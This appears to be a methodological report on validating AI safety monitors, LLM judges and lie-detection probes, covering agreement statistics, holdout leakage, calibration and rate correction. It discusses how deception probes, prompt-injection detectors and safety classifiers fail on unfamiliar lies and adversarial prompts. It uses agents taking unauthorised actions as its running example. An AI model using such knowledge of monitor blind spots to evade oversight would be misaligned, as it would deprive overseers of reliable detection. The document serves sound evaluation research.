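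The scorers disagreed on about seven indicators per company. All the authors discussed each disagreement, which should have made the final scores more reliable than either scorer's own. But a single indicator separates each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft from the next, so another team could easily have ranked them in a different order. Another team would be much less likely to reverse the gap between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and the other companies, because it averages 34 percentage points, or about ten indicators.

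### When most incidents get the same label

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) investigated how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately coded 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database using written rules. They judged whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez reported both percent agreement and kappa, from which readers can calculate the agreement expected by chance.

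| Decision | Percent agreement | Kappa | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI was central | 91% | 0.47 | 83% |
| What stopped the system | 80% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Whether a stop was feasible | 60% | 0.32 | 41% |

The models agreed more often on whether AI was central than on what stopped the system, but the two kappas are almost identical because chance agreement was much higher on the first question. The two coders in the Australian university study agreed on only 57% of cases, yet their kappa of 0.395 was not far below the models' kappas.

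Perez argues that kappa understates agreement when most incidents fall into one category and recommends reading it alongside percent agreement. This argument is reasonable for the first two rows of the table but much weaker for the feasibility labels, where expected agreement was only 41% and the models gave different answers for 40% of the incidents.

Perez's main finding was that nothing had stopped the system in 80% of the 1,213 incidents in which AI was central. The finding holds among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout, where the figure was 82.6%. A kappa of 0.46 would not meet any of the thresholds Caban proposes, but the labels are good enough to support the claim that most systems in this database were not stopped.

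Perez's explanation of why the incidents were not stopped is less secure, because it depends on the feasibility labels. In the final coding, there are 632 incidents where a stop was possible but something was missing, and in 506 of these it was legal authority. Under the codebook, coders had to choose legal authority whenever the harm came from AI-generated content spread on platforms. Both models cited this rule in their reasons for 249 of the 506. Their agreement on those incidents shows only that they followed the rule, which could itself be wrong.

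The study also shows that a good pilot result may not last. As Perez clarified the rules over three pilots, kappa for what stopped the system rose from 0.23 to 0.56 and then to 0.77, the last on incidents not used to write the rules. On the full set it fell to 0.46. Only 80 incidents were set aside for the pilots, and kappa is imprecise in small samples, so the 0.77 may have been partly luck.

Perez checked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the label in five. The 24 were not a random sample, so the result is not an error rate for the whole study, but it shows that two models can agree on a label that an expert rejects.

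### When a judge agrees with people as well as they agree with each other

Developers often defend an LLM judge by showing that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. There is a good argument for this. Two people who each mislabel a random 10% of transcripts will agree on 82%. If a judge also makes random mistakes and agrees with each person on 82%, it must mislabel 10% too, so it is as accurate as they are. However, a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another, since a perfect judge would agree with each person on 90%.

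The argument depends on the judge and the people making unrelated mistakes. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) provide a useful test in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, which studies how 14 language models respond when a user disputes an answer. An LLM judge labelled 32,340 responses, recording, among other things, whether the model maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim. One expert labelled 320 of the responses, and a second labelled 100 of those 320 without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's.

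| What was labelled | Kappa, judge and first expert | Kappa, two experts |
|---|---|---|
| What happened to the claim | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Whose authority the model relied on | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| How it treated the user socially | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| What support it gave | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Whether it apologised | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The judge did about as well as the second expert at coding what happened to the claim. Alnasser and colleagues infer that much of the difficulty comes from the fine distinctions in the codebook and is not specific to the judge. This has some support, because both kappas rise to 0.67 when they combine "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced".

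However, when the two experts agreed on one of the four outcomes, the judge gave the same label only 44.9% of the time. The experts found these cases clear enough to agree on, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain the judge's errors. The two similar kappas do not reveal this problem because they do not show whether the judge and the experts had trouble with the same responses.

The 44.9% is hard to reconcile with the judge's 70.9% agreement with the first expert on the full 320 responses. The experts agreed on 69 of the 100 responses, so the judge matched them on about 31 of those 69. Even if it had also matched the first expert on all 31 responses where the experts disagreed, it would have matched that expert on only 62% of the 100. Either the judge did unusually badly on this subset or one of the figures is wrong.

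The experts' kappa of 0.54 is also imprecise. With 100 responses, the usual approximation gives a range of about 0.41 to 0.67 for the true value, so the judge could be noticeably worse than the second expert. The finding that models maintained their claims in 65% of responses depends on the disputed distinction between maintaining and modifying a claim. It is safer to say that models kept the claim in some form in about 83% of responses.

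Agreement between people can also be too low to be a useful standard. Caban cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated language models' responses on mental health. Their intraclass correlations ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and their alpha was −0.203, which is worse than chance. A judge that only matched the psychiatrists would have almost no value. If matching people were enough, developers could make their judges pass by writing a vaguer codebook. In such cases, Caban advises defining the concept better and leaving the threshold where it is.

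The comparison is more useful for rejecting a judge when people agree. In another study that Caban cites, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.835. A GPT-4o-mini judge reached 0.567 and a group of three language models reached 0.432, so neither could replace a person. A text-matching program reached 0.049, little better than chance.

A judge can also agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still ruin a comparison between models. Suppose two people each mislabel a random 10% of 1,000 transcripts, and 100 of the transcripts come from a new model. A judge that mislabels all 100 of the new model's transcripts and no others will agree with each person on 82% of the transcripts, the same rate at which the two people agree with each other.

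Percent agreement is also misleading when violations are rare. Suppose two people have the invented monitor's sensitivity and specificity and make their mistakes independently. At 2% prevalence, they will agree with each other on 95.5% of transcripts. The program that flags nothing will agree with each of them on 96.4%, so by this measure it is better than a person. Kappa avoids this mistake because it is 0.35 between the two people and 0 between the program and either person.

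In 2025, Calderon and colleagues proposed a stricter comparison called the alternative annotator test. It needs at least three people who label the same items. The tester sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that person comes closer to the others' labels. The tester repeats this for each person, then uses a significance test to decide which of them the judge can replace. The judge gets a small margin because it is cheaper than a person, and it passes if it can replace at least half of the people.

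This test is better than comparing two kappas, because the judge and the people label the same items and the test allows for chance. Two experts, as in the study by Alnasser and colleagues, would be too few. But the test treats the other people's labels as correct, so it can't detect a misreading that they share with the judge. If closeness means the number of matching labels, the program that flags nothing could also pass on a large random sample with few violations. Testers can reduce this risk by including plenty of transcripts that people marked as violations. They can also run the test separately for each model to find errors concentrated in one of them.

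## Holdout samples

If a tool's makers measure its agreement with a reference standard on the same items they used to improve it, the result will be too high. To prevent this, a team can divide its labelled items into three groups before it starts. It uses the development data to build the tool and the tuning data to choose between versions or set a threshold. It leaves the holdout sample alone until the tool is final, then uses it for one test.

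Researchers don't always use these terms this way. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) studies probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, as detectors of deception. It describes holding out 150 samples from three datasets to select the best probe. Under the definitions above, those samples are tuning data. The selected probe's score on them will tend to be too high, because it may have scored best partly by luck.

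### Rewording as training

Revising an LLM judge's prompt or codebook fits the judge to the transcripts used for the revision, though its makers may not think of this as training. Suppose the team behind the invented monitor tries a draft prompt on 100 transcripts and finds that the monitor missed three in which the agent emailed someone outside the company. The team adds a sentence about outside emails, and the monitor now catches all three. The team can no longer use those three transcripts to test the monitor, because it wrote the new sentence to fit them. It can't use the other 97 either, because it would have changed the sentence again if the monitor had then made errors on them.

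*Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) reports that two rewritten codebooks raised the average agreement between four LLM raters and human judgments on a translation task from 0.633 to 0.672 with one and 0.689 with the other. A team that tries many wordings and keeps the best is therefore optimising, much as a training algorithm does.

Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, recommend exploring prompts, selecting one, and then evaluating it on data that played no part in the selection. They also advise researchers to decide beforehand how much agreement would be enough for their purpose, which gives them a reason to stop rewording the prompt before it overfits the tuning data.

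In *The As-If Machine*, a study of stories that people write with an AI's help, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) revised a codebook over three rounds, each with 20 new items. They used none of these items in the validation.

### Routes of leakage

Leakage occurs when test items or their labels influence the tool or the coders in any way. It can happen even if nobody opens the holdout file early.

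Near-duplicates often contaminate holdout samples. Suppose a team has 10,000 transcripts from five attempts at each of 2,000 tasks. If the team splits the transcripts randomly into a development half and a holdout half, about 94% of the tasks will have attempts in both. A monitor could then do well on the holdout by recognising tasks from the development half. The team can avoid this by keeping all the attempts at a task in the same half.

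Shared templates cause a similar problem. If one script produced all the transcripts with violations and the ordinary ones came from real work, a monitor can learn to recognise the script. New transcripts from the same script won't expose the mistake.

The language model behind a judge may have been trained on a public benchmark's test items and their answers. Outsiders usually can't inspect a company's training data to check for this, so items written after the model was trained are safer.

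A holdout sample is also less independent when its coders helped write the codebook. They remember the cases behind each rule and can fill gaps in the codebook from memory, so their labels may match those of a tool developed from the same discussions. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that their language model agreed more with the rater who had written its prompt than with the other rater. Coders who know only the written codebook give a fairer test.

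### Reusing a holdout

A team can also make a holdout less reliable by testing on it repeatedly. Suppose the holdout contains 50 unauthorised actions and the team tests 20 versions of its prompt. Every version has a true sensitivity of 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. At least one version still has a 63% chance of catching 45 or more of the 50, which would let the team report a sensitivity of 90% or higher. Real rewordings of a prompt share many mistakes, so the effect would usually be smaller.

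If the team had fixed all 20 versions in advance, a statistician could correct for the number of attempts. The correction is much harder when the reuse is adaptive, meaning each result influences what the team tries next.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) used artificial data to show the danger of reusing a holdout set. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 items, and each item had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, kept those that also did so in the holdout set, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63% because it combined many attributes that correlated with the holdout labels by chance.

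The reusable holdout, a remedy for overfitting to holdout data, puts a program called Thresholdout between the team and that data. Suppose the program's tolerance is about four percentage points, and one version of a monitor catches 82% of cases in the tuning data and 80% in the holdout. The two figures are close, so the program only confirms the 82%. Another version catches 95% in the tuning data and 80% in the holdout. This time the program reports the holdout figure with a small random error, perhaps as 81%, and counts this answer toward a fixed limit. The team learns that the second version has overfitted to the tuning data but gets too little information to start fitting the monitor to the holdout.

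Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that the permitted number of uses grows roughly with the square of the holdout's size. According to *The Generic Holdout*, this number grows only in proportion to the size if analysts reuse a holdout adaptively without the protection of the reusable holdout method.

The method is less useful for rare behaviour because it needs a large holdout to begin with. Even for a single test, a team needs about 384 true cases to estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within four points. A team with 50 cases would do better to test only the final version and collect a new holdout for the next version.

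### What each split can show

A random split is the easiest way to create a holdout, but it supports only a narrow claim. The table shows what the makers of the invented monitor could learn from different splits.

| Split | What the team holds out | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Transcripts picked at random | The monitor works on more transcripts of the same kind |
| Time | All transcripts after a certain date | It kept working as agents and tasks changed over that period |
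| Source | All transcripts from one company or dataset | It works on material from a new source |
| Model family | All agents that run on one developer's models | It works on agents with an unfamiliar model behind them |
| Behaviour type | All cases of one kind of violation | It can catch a kind of violation missing from the development data |

A tool can pass one of these tests and fail another. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) left whole risk topics out of a classifier's training and then tested whether it could recognise them as unsafe. Accuracy dropped notably only for copyright violations, to 62.2%. This is good evidence about how the classifier handles new topics, but not new sources, because all the topics came from the same dataset.

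The table is also incomplete because task format can matter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found that changing questions from multiple choice to open answers moved models' measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. The two formats also used different scoring methods, so the models may have behaved equally safely in both. But a test on new multiple-choice questions would not have revealed the difference in measured safety.

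### Malicious prompts from new sources

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compares random splits with splits by source for detectors of malicious prompts, which include requests for harmful content and instructions that attackers hide in material an AI agent reads. Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained probes on the internal activity of language models.

On random splits, a probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996. It did equally well (0.997) on official test sets from six of the datasets, which contained new prompts from familiar sources. Fomin then trained the probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUC fell to 0.912. Out of 1,000 pairs of a malicious and a harmless prompt, the probe would rank about 4 in the wrong order under the random split and 88 when the source was new.

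Across four language models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. The drop also varied between datasets. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another, so a team that held out a single dataset could easily misjudge the size of the drop.

One likely reason is that 11 of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless. A probe could get those labels right just by identifying the dataset, and a separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. This can't be the whole explanation, because a gap of 12.5 points remained among five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. Removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts barely changed the result, and Fomin does not claim that they caused the gap. Part of the fall in AUC may come from ranking the scores of many separately trained probes together, since their scales can differ.

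### New kinds of lie

Kretschmar and colleagues introduced LIARS' BENCH in 2025 to test lie detectors on several kinds of lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) uses four parts of it. In one, the model follows an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself. In another, it hides that it knows the user's gender. In the other two, the request has a harmful purpose and the model either picks a wrong answer or denies having the relevant knowledge.

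Moustafa and colleagues tested a probe that reads a model's internal activity after a follow-up question about whether its last answer was deceptive. For Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, a probe trained on a different collection of lies had an average AUC of 0.41, which is worse than guessing. When they trained a new probe on half of each test dataset and tested it on the other half, the average AUC was 0.93. The model's activity therefore contained enough information to separate the labels, but the probe trained on the other collection did not capture it.

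Some detectors usually gave honest answers higher lie scores than unfamiliar lies. One simple probe had an AUC of 0.76 on lies about the model itself, but 0.14 when the model falsely denied having hazardous knowledge. Reversing its scores would raise the second AUC to 0.86 but lower the first to 0.24.

This is strong evidence against trusting a lie detector that has only passed tests on familiar lies. It is weaker evidence about which kinds of lie are hard to detect, because the source of the data changed along with the type of lie. The 0.93 is also a random-split result, which Moustafa and colleagues call optimistic. On a second model, Gemma-2-27B, the two averages were closer, at 0.50 and 0.77.

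Data for testing probes on new kinds of lie can be hard to find. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) also tests probes on three unfamiliar kinds from LIARS' BENCH, but data for all three was available for only one of its four language models.

### Safety classifiers on public and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared safety classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

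Some of these drops come mostly from the higher share of harmful prompts in the new set, not from the prompts being unfamiliar. About 93% of the new prompts were harmful, compared with about 62% of the public ones, so a classifier that lets most prompts through would be less accurate on the new set anyway. Over the whole study, LlamaGuard-3-8B blocked 21.8% of harmful prompts and allowed 97.3% of harmless ones. At those rates on both sets, its accuracy would have dropped by about 24 points, nearly all of the 26 that Young reports.

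The same calculation accounts for only about 3 of Qwen3Guard's 57 points, so that classifier did perform much worse on the new prompts. The reason is unclear. The classifier may have been trained on the public prompts, though Young acknowledges that the study can't prove this contamination. The new prompts were also harder, because Young wrote them to get past classifiers by presenting harmful requests as ordinary professional work. A fairer comparison would use new prompts of the same style and difficulty as the public ones, with the same share of harmful requests.

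### How many true cases a test needs

A holdout without leakage can still be too small to measure sensitivity well. At 2% prevalence, 200 random transcripts will contain about four unauthorised actions, with a 9% chance of one or none. If there are four and the monitor catches three, the measured sensitivity is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. The other 196 transcripts can give a good estimate of specificity but don't help estimate sensitivity.

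To estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within ten points, the team would need about 62 true cases, and finding them would take about 3,100 random transcripts. To get within five points, it would need about 246 cases and 12,300 transcripts, more than the company's agents produced.

Some tests produce no failures. In *Evaluation Blindness*, for example, two coders agreed on all 20 incidents. When *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, at the 95% level, which is known as the rule of three. This is because the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the failure rate, and that chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

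Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a safety test needs 299 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1%. By the same calculation, ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials. The trials have to be roughly independent, so 300 attempts at the same task would not be enough for the 1% claim.

A test without failures may also be poor evidence that a model has improved. Kaur considers a test with 520 prompts and a model whose rate of harmful outputs is either 0.1% or 0.05%. Finding no harmful outputs would be 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it barely helps to distinguish the two rates.

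### Enriched samples

Teams can find more true cases by sampling heavily from the kinds of transcripts where violations are common. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 transcripts involve deleting files or sending messages outside the company, and these contain 150 of the 200 unauthorised actions. The monitor catches 135 of the 150 but only 25 of the other 50.

The team labels all 1,000 of these transcripts and a random fifth of the remaining 9,000. It reads 2,800 transcripts in total and would typically find 160 true cases. A purely random sample would need about 8,000 transcripts to find as many. The monitor has caught 140 of the 160, or 88%, but this overestimates its overall catch rate because the sample contains too many of the cases that the monitor is good at catching.

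Reweighting corrects this by counting each transcript as many times as needed to represent the ones the team left out. The 1,000 risky transcripts count once, and the others count five times. The ten true cases among the others become 50, and the five that the monitor caught become 25. The estimate is then (135 + 25) / (150 + 50), or 80%. But those ten cases now have a large influence on the estimate, and a different result on one of them would move it by 2.5 points.

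The correction works only if the team knows each transcript's chance of selection, so the team can't reweight a collection of interesting examples that colleagues happened to remember. The team also has to include some transcripts from every group, even the groups that look safe.

Published figures from enriched samples may not hold for the full dataset. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, asked people to label a sample that deliberately included many items on which LLM judges disagreed. A GPT-4o-mini judge missed 24 (40%) of the 60 items that people labelled as successful attacks. Its miss rate on the whole benchmark is probably lower, because judges tend to disagree on harder items.

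Raw agreement on such a sample can also be misleading. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) checked a judge of privacy leaks on a balanced subset because the judge reported leaks in only 18.9% of all items. On a random subset, it could have scored well by always answering "no". The paper warns that agreement on the balanced subset is not the judge's accuracy at the natural rate of leaks. Ashkinaze and colleagues avoided the problem by reporting agreement on 100 random items separately from agreement on items selected using the model's labels.

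### When only a few dozen companies or laws exist

Governance tools often cover every member of a small population. The AI Safety Index grades nine companies, and the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scores 13. A scorecard that makes claims only about the companies it covers doesn't need to generalise to others, and new coders can check its scores directly. A holdout matters when someone wants to apply the same codebook or LLM coder to companies or laws that its makers have not examined.

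The team should then hold out whole companies or laws. If the Transparency Index held out 260 of its 1,300 scores at random, its rules would still be based on documents from all 13 companies. Holding out three companies would better test whether the rules work on an unfamiliar company, though three may be too few to represent the rest.

Even a perfect result on five held-out laws would be weak evidence, because an LLM coder that was right only 55% of the time would get all five right about one time in 20. Testing more provisions per law would help, but a clearly drafted law will be easy to code throughout, so 20 provisions from one law are weaker evidence than one provision from each of 20 laws.

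Fomin's method of leaving out one dataset at a time offers a partial solution. With 20 laws, a team could build an automatic coder from 19, test it on the remaining one, and repeat this until each law had been tested. This uses all the data, but the team must rebuild the coder each time. But people who have read all 20 laws can't forget one while they write a codebook. If they revise the rules after seeing the 20 results, all the laws become development data. All 16 companies in Wang and colleagues' study of White House commitments are also development data, because the researchers developed their scoring criteria while scoring them.

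A team that writes its codebook by hand can set aside a few lesser-known companies or laws before anyone reads them. It can also test the codebook on newer ones, such as a law passed after the codebook was final or a company added in the next edition of a scorecard. But legislators borrow wording from earlier laws, and companies revise old policies more often than they write new ones, so the team should look for copied passages before treating a new document as a new case.

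## Calibrating scores and correcting measured rates

A clean holdout can show how often the monitor's flags are right. A reviewer may also look at the score for a single transcript, and an executive may look at the share of transcripts flagged last month, so each of these numbers needs its own check. A score of 0.8 is calibrated if 80% of the transcripts that receive it contain an unauthorised action. The flagged share is accurate if it equals the share of that month's transcripts that contain an unauthorised action.

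### When a score of 0.8 means 80%

Suppose the invented monitor gives every transcript one of four scores and flags those with 0.5 or more.

| Monitor's score | Transcripts | Unauthorised actions | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 156 | 40 | 26% |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| 0.01 | 8,644 | 10 | 0.1% |

A reliability diagram plots the observed share on the vertical axis against the score on the horizontal axis. A calibrated tool's points lie on the diagonal. The monitor's four points all lie below it, so the monitor overstates the risk. Points based on few labels can be far off. If a team labelled only 20 of the transcripts that scored 0.8 and found 12 cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from 36% to 81%, so the score could still be right.

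The monitor still ranks transcripts well, with an AUC of 0.96. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged, and a badly calibrated tool can still rank well. Adding up this monitor's scores as if they were probabilities would give an expected total of 524 unauthorised actions instead of 200.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, penalises poor calibration as well as poor ranking. It is the average squared difference between each score and the truth, where a case counts as 1 and a non-case as 0. For a transcript scored 0.8, the squared difference is 0.04 if it is a case and 0.64 if it isn't. A perfect Brier score is zero, but when cases are rare, a low one means little without a baseline. The monitor's Brier score is 0.0164, and a program that gave every transcript a score of 0.02 would get 0.0196.

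Recalibration uses labelled data to convert a tool's scores into more accurate ones. The simplest method replaces each score with the observed share, so 0.8 becomes 0.60. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, which requires fewer labels. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down, which can correct more irregular errors but requires more labels. Replacing the four scores with the observed shares lowers the monitor's Brier score to 0.0117 and leaves its AUC at 0.96. This improvement is slightly overstated because the new scores were tested on the same transcripts used to set them.

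Recalibrated scores also become inaccurate when prevalence changes. If only 5 transcripts in 10,000 contained an unauthorised action, about 3.5% of transcripts with a recalibrated score of 0.60 would actually contain one, even if the monitor responded to each kind of transcript exactly as before.

### Severity scores for coding agents

Monitors often rate how serious a problem is instead of how likely it is. *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), by Apollo Research, which builds monitors for AI agents, tested 16 language models on this task. The models rated transcripts from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic, irreversible harm).

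Apollo took real coding sessions, had a language model insert a failure into each, and filtered out implausible results, which left 2,904 transcripts in three datasets. There were five types of failure: exposed credentials such as passwords, exposed personal data, unwanted deletions, ignored instructions, and broader safety and security problems. Each judge saw the whole transcript and a rubric for the type of failure, but not what Apollo had inserted or how severe it was meant to be.

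The study used Spearman correlation and mean absolute error. Spearman correlation measures how closely the judge's ranking matches the reference ranking, which is all that matters to someone who wants to read the worst 50 transcripts. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score and the reference score. It matters when, for example, every score above 8 triggers a review.

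Claude Opus 4.8 was the best single judge at ranking, with a correlation of 0.90, while GPT-5.5 had the smallest average error, at 0.90 points. Two transcripts show why the measures can favour different judges. In one, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, which changed live data (reference score 8). In the other, an agent saved a website token that is public by design (reference score 2). Opus 4.8 scored them 5 and 3, which is the right order, but a review threshold of 7 would miss the serious case. GPT-5.5 gave both a 7, so the same threshold would catch the serious case but also flag the harmless one.

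Some of these differences were systematic. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to score high and the Claude models low. Averaging repeated scores from one judge reduces random variation but not this bias. Averaging scores across judges from different companies worked better because some of their biases cancelled out. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 together reached a correlation of 0.91 and an error of 0.85. Apollo picked the best combinations on the same transcripts it used to score them, which it acknowledges overstates the benefit.

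The main weakness is the reference standard, because language models produced that too. Apollo ran each transcript through several models and rounds of correction, giving them details of the inserted failure. It revised this process until the results matched its staff's judgement in 99 of 100 cases reviewed by hand. That is reassuring, but Apollo used those cases to tune the process, so they weren't a holdout. Scores from Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 had a correlation of 0.93, higher than any judge's correlation with the reference. The two models may share mistakes, or they may sometimes be right where the reference is wrong, and the study can't show which.

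Apollo sensibly advises readers to treat the results as comparisons between judges. The study is good evidence that a threshold chosen for one judge may be wrong for another. It doesn't show what share of transcripts scoring 8 in real use contain a serious violation, because Apollo inserted the failures and so determined how common they were.

### From the flagged rate to the true rate

The invented monitor flags 3.56% of transcripts, although only 2% contain an unauthorised action. The flagged rate combines the cases it catches with its false alarms:

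flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

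For the monitor, this is (0.0356 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.0156 / 0.78, which is 2.0%.

The correction works only while the monitor's error rates stay the same. Suppose the company's agents start using a new tool that confuses the monitor, and its specificity falls from 98% to 97% without anyone noticing. The monitor now flags 4.54% of transcripts. The company still uses 98% in the formula and gets 0.0254 / 0.78, or about 3.3%. It then reports that unauthorised actions have risen by more than 60%, though the true rate is still 2%.

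An unnoticed change in sensitivity would distort the estimate less. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%, the corrected estimate would be 1.7%. This is because a change in specificity affects the 98% of transcripts that are ordinary, while a change in sensitivity affects only the 2% that are cases. A team that monitors rare violations should therefore recheck its false-alarm rate often, even if it worries more about missed cases.

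### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from labelled samples, and their uncertainty carries over into the corrected rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes it. In simplified form, the variance of the corrected rate is:

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *r*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

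Here *p* is the flagged rate among *n* transcripts, *r* is the corrected rate, *s* is sensitivity and *c* is specificity. The team estimated specificity from *m*₀ ordinary transcripts and sensitivity from *m*₁ true cases. Labelling more transcripts with the monitor shrinks only the first term, so shrinking the other two requires more human labels.

In simulations with a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, intervals based on the raw rate almost never contained the true value. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, as they should, but they can be wide. When Lee and colleagues estimated how often people preferred each of six chatbots to its rivals, the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average.

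### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

Prediction-powered inference is another way to correct a rate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) starts with the average of the machine's labels on a large set and subtracts the machine's average error, measured on a small set that people have also labelled.

Suppose people label a random 500 of the 10,000 transcripts. They would typically find 10 unauthorised actions, while the monitor would flag about 18 of the 500. The monitor's rate is therefore about 1.56 percentage points too high, and subtracting this from 3.56% gives 2.0%. The team can make this correction without calculating the monitor's sensitivity or specificity.

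A later version, *PPI++* (2023), gives the machine's labels less weight when they are less informative. The table shows the typical 95% margin of error for each method with the same 500 human labels, calculated using the usual approximation.

| Method | Estimated rate |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.0% ± 1.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 2.0% ± 1.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.0% ± 1.4 points |
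| PPI++ | 2.0% ± 1.0 point |

Two of the estimates that use the monitor are worse than the estimate from human labels alone, even though the monitor processed 20 times as many transcripts as people did. It mislabels 2.36% of transcripts, more than the share that are cases, so measuring its errors is at least as hard as counting the cases directly. At a prevalence of 50%, the Rogan–Gladen correction would do better than human labels alone, with a margin of error of 3.6 points instead of 4.4.

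The order of the methods in the table partly reflects a general result. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. It also shows that PPI++, with the best weight, is as precise as an estimator designed to use all the information in both sets of labels.

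The savings in human work are still limited. With PPI++, the 500 labels give about as precise an estimate as 750 would without the monitor. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Developers who use an older model to evaluate their newest one should therefore expect to keep paying people for labels.

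Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction despite its wider margin of error, because it still works when prevalence changes. Suppose the share of transcripts with unauthorised actions rises from 2% to 6% and the company keeps using its old human labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 6.0%, but prediction-powered inference gives 5.1%. If the share stays at 2% but the monitor's specificity falls to 97%, both methods are wrong, giving 3.3% and 3.0% respectively. A fresh random sample of human labels solves both problems, because it measures the monitor's errors under current conditions.

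### Comparing two models

Lee and colleagues assume that a judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is correct, which they consider reasonable when the judge and its instructions stay the same. But Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the same judge's error rates can differ greatly between the models it grades.

Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions that have known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using the same error rates for both models, widened that gap to 33.0 points, with an interval from 19.4 to 49.3. The correction therefore increased the error, and the whole interval favored the less accurate model.

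The cause is the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, or Youden's *J*, which is 0 when the verdicts carry no information. The judge's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies any error in the other figures. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, putting it at 14.9 points.

Error rates might differ partly because of style. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges and found that three favoured longer answers, a Claude model favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. A judge that favours long answers could overrate a wordy model, and more verdicts from the same judge won't reveal this. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that comparisons between answers can't by themselves separate quality from the judge's preference for a style of presentation,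 but that a few trusted labels can test for that preference.

Fiedler recommends reporting *J* separately for each model and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between them. The shared correction is attractive because it requires less labeling, but a team loses part of that benefit because it must label answers from both models to find out whether they can share error rates. Comparing *J* can still miss a problem. On mathematics questions, the difference in *J* was small enough to be chance and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction made Gemma appear clearly less accurate.

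### Replacing the judge

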